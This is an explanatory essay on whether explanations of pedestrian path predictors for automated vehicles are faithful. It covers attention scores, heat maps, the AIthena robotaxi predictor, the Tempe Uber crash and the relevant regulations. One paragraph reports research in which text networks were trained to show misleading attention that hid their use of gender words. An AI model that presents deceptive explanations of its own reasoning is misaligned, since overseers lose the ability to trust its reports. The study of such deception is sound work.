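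It is easy to explain a pedestrian's movement in a way that is plausible but wrong. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that people stop abruptly to check a phone or change direction to greet someone. A social force model has no term for checking a phone, so if a network has adjusted the forces to fit such a stop, the plot may show strong repulsion from a person nearby, and a reader will probably accept that as the reason. SFMGNet's force-by-force reading of one pedestrian has this weakness, since nobody checked the forces against anything except the explanation they seemed to support.

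Comparing an explanation with human judgement tests only whether it is plausible. *On the Road to Clarity* (2024) compares heat maps from a driver-assistance network with maps of where people looked. The heat maps mark the parts of the camera image that most affected the network's prediction. The average score was 0.53, which means that the heat map was about half a standard deviation above its own average at the points people looked at. The score expected by chance is 0. A higher score would make the heat maps more humanlike but not necessarily more faithful, because a network may rely on something that no driver would look at, and a faithful heat map should then get a low score.

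The same work also altered the input, for example by adding pedestrians, and observed how the prediction changed. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, and it revealed some abnormal predictions that could matter for traffic safety.

### Is attention an explanation?

Attention scores can seem to explain a network's output because the network uses them to calculate it. For example, if a network gives an approaching car a score of 0.69 and a parked car 0.31, the approaching car seems to have mattered more.

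In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace disputed the claim that attention explains a network's output. In networks that classify texts and answer questions, they found that the attention on a word often agreed poorly with other measures of its importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed the word. They then shuffled the attention scores while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed, and in many cases the output barely changed. They also searched for and found very different scores that gave nearly the same output.

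A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the network combines a value of 0.50 for the approaching car with 0.48 for the parked one. The values are similar because earlier layers have already mixed information about both cars into each of them. Then

original scores: 0.69 · 0.50 + 0.31 · 0.48 ≈ 0.494

swapped scores: 0.31 · 0.50 + 0.69 · 0.48 ≈ 0.486

The explanation has reversed, but the result has changed by less than 2%. The network may well depend on the approaching car, but the attention score at this layer doesn't measure how much.

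Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had made up new attention scores for each example separately, whereas a network learns its attention together with all its other weights. For a fairer test, they trained complete networks to give the same answers as the original with different attention, which worked to some extent. But when they fixed the scores inside a simpler network, it did better with the original scores than with the altered ones, so the original scores had captured something real about the task.

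They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't refute the first. But they agreed that attention can be irrelevant. On some datasets, a network that gave every word the same score did about as well as the original, so the original's learned attention could hardly explain its success.

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained networks to give almost no attention to words that reveal a person's gender while still using those words to predict the person's occupation. People who saw the manipulated attention scores tended to believe that gender had played no part in the prediction. Attention scores can therefore mislead people when a network has been trained to produce particular scores, although they can be informative in ordinary networks.

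That result matters for hybrids such as TPK, which train a network's attention to resemble a hand-written rule. The training isn't meant to deceive, but it rewards scores that look right to a traffic expert, which makes them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. To test faithfulness, an engineer has to remove or move the road user with the highest score and check whether the forecast changes more than when the same is done to the others.

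AIthena's *D6.3 Lessons learned and policy recommendations* (2026), a report by researchers from an EU-funded project on trustworthy AI for automated vehicles, describes a model that reads road images and writes out a "thought process" alongside its risk rating. The researchers consider this text useful for engineers but not a sufficient technical explanation of the model's decision.

### Can people use the explanations?

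A more demanding test is to ask people to use an explanation, for example to predict the model's output in a new case or to notice when the model is wrong. SFMGNet, Neural Social Physics, SocialCVAE and TPK do not include such a test. In each paper, the people who built the model interpreted its forces, maps or attention scores themselves, already knowing how it worked.

Studies in other fields suggest the benefit is uncertain. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw a formula with two inputs and their weights. Others saw more inputs, or only the model's answer.

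People who saw the simple formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at correcting its large mistake on an unusual apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the additional information distracted them from what was unusual about the apartment. An engineer following four force curves might similarly overlook that the pedestrian is pushing a bicycle.

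In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had people predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations of other cases. Of the five explanation methods, one clearly helped people predict outputs for tabular data, and another helped them predict how the output would change if the input changed. The other effects were too small to distinguish from chance. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict whether the explanations helped them, so a force plot that seems to make sense may not help people predict what a model will do.

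A pedestrian hybrid would not be hard to test this way. Researchers could show engineers a scene and the model's forecast, show half of them the forces as well, and ask everyone where the predicted path would go if the car were absent. If the forces help people understand the model, the engineers who saw them should give answers closer to the model's prediction. A second set of scenes with planted mistakes could test whether the forces help people find the cause. Social forces have a reasonable chance of helping in both tests, because each one has a direction and a size that a person can picture. But the apartment study shows that the two tests can give different results.

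Okanovic and colleagues cite ISO 24028, a standard that recognises that different groups need different kinds of explanation. A passenger may only want to know that the car has detected someone at the kerb. An accident investigator needs the values that led to a particular forecast, while a safety assessor needs to know how the model behaves in general, including in scenes nobody has recorded. Plots of the forces on one pedestrian could help the investigator but are of little use to the assessor.

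### A hybrid for a robotaxi

The AIthena project's *D1.2 User group needs report and technical use case definition* (2024) describes a planned hybrid predictor for robotaxis, meant to balance performance and explainability. A network would process the scene. Its outputs would go into a social force model, an expert model that would make the final prediction using forces from obstacles, lane boundaries and other people.

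The developers described an early version in a model card, a short document that explains an AI model's purpose, training and possible failures. *Long-term pedestrian trajectory prediction model* (Stolz, Okanovic and Ahmetspahic, 2023) describes a convolutional network, a type that detects visual patterns. Its input is a 250 by 250 pixel map of the scene that shows where pedestrians can walk and how they have recently moved.

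Stolz and colleagues chose the hybrid to make the model easier to explain, and argued that the built-in physical laws would force the network to comply with them. In the same part of the card, they admit a gap in this transparency argument, which is that the model still depends on what it learns from the image and so could show the "black box" behaviour of ordinary networks.

The image may be too coarse for the social force model. The card gives a range of 200 m in each direction from the centre. If that figure is correct, 250 pixels cover 400 m, so each pixel is 1.6 m wide. A pedestrian standing on the kerb and one who has already stepped into the road could fall in the same pixel. The model would then calculate precise forces from an imprecise road edge, and the force plots would not show the imprecision.

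The planned test was better than most in this field. Stolz and colleagues prepared about 500,000 training images from three of inD's intersections and about 100,000 test images from the fourth, so the model would have been tested at an intersection it wasn't trained on. They also intended to compare it with published models that were purely learned or purely physical. However, the card is for version 0.0, and its fields for results, number of layers, technical limitations and risks are blank. The card also mentions no plan to test whether anyone understands the forecasts.

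By 2025 the predictor had changed. *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development* (Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a convolutional network followed by a kinematic layer with different equations for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. Neither this report nor AIthena's summary of its final event in October 2025 mentions social forces, and the summary describes the robotaxi predictor as using deep learning. The model is still a hybrid, but its expert part now keeps predicted movements physically possible instead of explaining them.

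Aranjuelo and colleagues varied the forecast length from 1 to 6 seconds and the observed history from 2 to 6 seconds, and tested the network with and without surrounding road users. They write that these tests provided crucial insights but give no error figures, so neither the card nor this later report has figures showing whether the original combination worked.

To explain the newer predictor, they use Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested such methods by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones. Grad-CAM's maps changed, as they should, while those of some other methods barely did. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because a heat map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network can't explain what the trained one learned.

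But Grad-CAM usually works on the last image layer, where this type of network has shrunk the picture 32-fold in width and height. If the newer predictor kept the 250-pixel image, its heat map would have only about 8 by 8 blocks, too coarse to separate a pedestrian from a car beside them. Aranjuelo and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations "do not fully reveal" how the network makes decisions internally.

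The new design only partly follows AIthena's own recommendation, in its lessons learned, to build explainability into a model's architecture instead of adding it afterwards. The kinematic layer is a readable part of the architecture, but the explanation of why the model expects a pedestrian to cross now comes from a heat map added afterwards.

### What investigators could name after the Tempe crash

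On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the vehicle's recordings and its rules for predicting paths.

The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the vehicle was travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph). It classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. What it predicted from there followed these rules:

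- The predicted path depended on a typical goal for that class of object and on the object's earlier positions.
- When the class changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions.
- An unknown object had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal, although the system could still predict a crossing from their velocity if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

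For example, the system could assign a newly classified bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of riding along that lane. That goal is sensible for most bicycles but wrong for one being pushed across the road. Each new classification also removed the evidence that the woman pushing the bicycle was crossing.

The vehicle had enough time to stop. The system limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. From 20 m/s, the vehicle would have travelled about 26 m during that build-up and another 16 m before stopping, for a total of 42 m. At 20 m/s, it covered that distance in 2.1 seconds, so a correct forecast at any time in the first 3.5 seconds after detection would have left enough room to stop.

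Fortune quoted an earlier NTSB document as stating that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This is the best-known account of the failure, and it describes a real gap. According to the NTSB's final report, however, the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so the rule about crosswalks did not directly determine her predicted path. The system also discarded her earlier positions, which probably mattered more. With those positions, even a constant velocity model would have shown her walking towards the vehicle's lane.

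The investigators could make this distinction because people had written the rules and the vehicle had recorded the classifications and predicted paths. Uber then changed the system to keep an object's history when its class changes. If one large network had calculated the path directly from the sensor data, the investigators could have shown that the forecast was wrong but would have had more trouble finding the cause.

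Another hand-written rule made the outcome worse. When the system detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking to check for a false alarm. It was also designed not to brake hard if that would only reduce the force of a collision. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the crash, and relied on the operator. Uber later changed this rule too, so that the system also brakes hard to make a collision less severe.

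Readable rules have limits even in this case. They explain what the system did after it classified the woman as a vehicle, but not why it classified her that way. They also did not prevent the crash, although Uber's engineers could have read them beforehand. The NTSB named the distracted safety operator as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Someone still has to check what will happen when a rule's assumption is false, and Uber had no adequate process for doing this.

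### What do rules and standards require?

The main rules and standards call for evidence that the vehicle behaves safely and that its developer has looked for ways it might behave unsafely, but none of them requires an interpretable pedestrian predictor.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h. This is close to the easiest possible prediction task, because the pedestrian is visible and already walking. Even a constant velocity model could predict that path, so a car could pass with a predictor that misses harder cases, such as someone who suddenly steps off the kerb.

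The broader UN regulation on automated driving systems relies less on fixed tests. The manufacturer must provide a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Assessors examine this argument and the company's safety management, and run tests on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in use. It can include a hybrid's readable part in the safety case, but a black-box predictor with good enough evidence can also pass.

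The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But for AI that is a safety component of a car, the Act leaves most of its requirements for high-risk systems to vehicle law. The European Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so the new rules could still require transparency. Okanovic and colleagues report that Europe's car manufacturers wanted the rules to depend on a vehicle's level of automation, not on the technology inside it. Requiring interpretable models would conflict with that, because the rule would depend on the technology.

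ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every component works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. The Tempe crash fits this description well. Under the standard, developers should identify conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour, test the system under those conditions and reduce the remaining risk, including risk from situations they have not yet thought of.

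An expert model can help safety assessment because engineers can derive a test from each of its assumptions. If a rule gives pedestrians a goal only near crosswalks, engineers can test the model on a pedestrian far from one. If the driving force assumes a constant heading, they can test it on a person who turns at the kerb. A network also has assumptions, but nobody has written them down, so engineers have to find them by searching through its failures. In a hybrid, a list of the expert part's assumptions will be incomplete because the network can add its own.

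ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar thinking to AI in road vehicles. It covers the data, training and testing of AI components and provides a framework for arguing that their errors don't create an unreasonable risk. It leaves the choice of model to the developer. AIthena's lessons learned recommend following it when validating AI-based systems.

Evidence from behaviour alone takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a predictor misses fewer than one crossing in 10,000. If the tests are independent and the predictor makes no mistakes, about 30,000 crossings are enough, because

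(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05

After retraining a network, the developer may have to repeat all of these tests. Correcting a separate hand-written rule, such as Uber's rule about an object's history, affects fewer cases, which the engineer can describe in advance. This advantage is smaller if the hybrid's network was trained with the old rule in place, because the network may have learned to compensate for it.

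Designers can also leave the predictor opaque and put a readable check after it. Aranjuelo and colleagues describe a safety monitor that checks the planned path for collisions and can switch to a fallback system. But to check whether the car will hit a pedestrian two seconds from now, the monitor needs a forecast of the pedestrian's position. If that forecast comes from the main predictor, the monitor inherits the predictor's mistakes, so it needs a forecast of its own. A simple expert model is a reasonable choice, even if it is less accurate, because it will probably make different mistakes.

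AIthena recommends that regulators go further and define minimum explainability requirements for predictive models, with visual evidence as an example. It also recommends that safety-critical perception systems record their explanations and uncertainty, as an event data recorder stores a car's speed before a crash. These records would help investigators, as the recordings from Tempe did. The explainability requirements could backfire if a heat map were enough to meet them, because developers could satisfy them with pictures that look reasonable but are not faithful to the model. A better requirement would include a test, such as removing the supposed cause and measuring how the forecast changes.

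### What developers disclose

Companies reveal little about the predictors in their cars. Waymo's researchers have published several neural predictors, including MultiPath++, Wayformer and MotionLM, but the papers don't show which version, if any, runs in its robotaxis or what rules are used with it. Tesla describes its driving software as an end-to-end neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. Such a system may not produce a separate pedestrian forecast. Investigators would then lack the intermediate step that was so informative in Tempe.

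Aranjuelo and colleagues note that intellectual property concerns may restrict outsiders' access to a supplier's sensor-fusion software and can limit what developers put in a model card. Readable rules help outside assessors only if the supplier lets them see those rules.

Companies are more willing to publish how their cars behave. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the company's robotaxis with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles and found that the robotaxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is much stronger evidence of safety than any force plot or heat map, and it doesn't require anyone outside the company to understand the predictor. But the result applies to the whole vehicle, in the cities and with the software versions studied. It can't show whether the predictor was good or whether cautious driving made up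 for its mistakes, which an assessor would want to know before the same predictor is used in a faster car or a different city.
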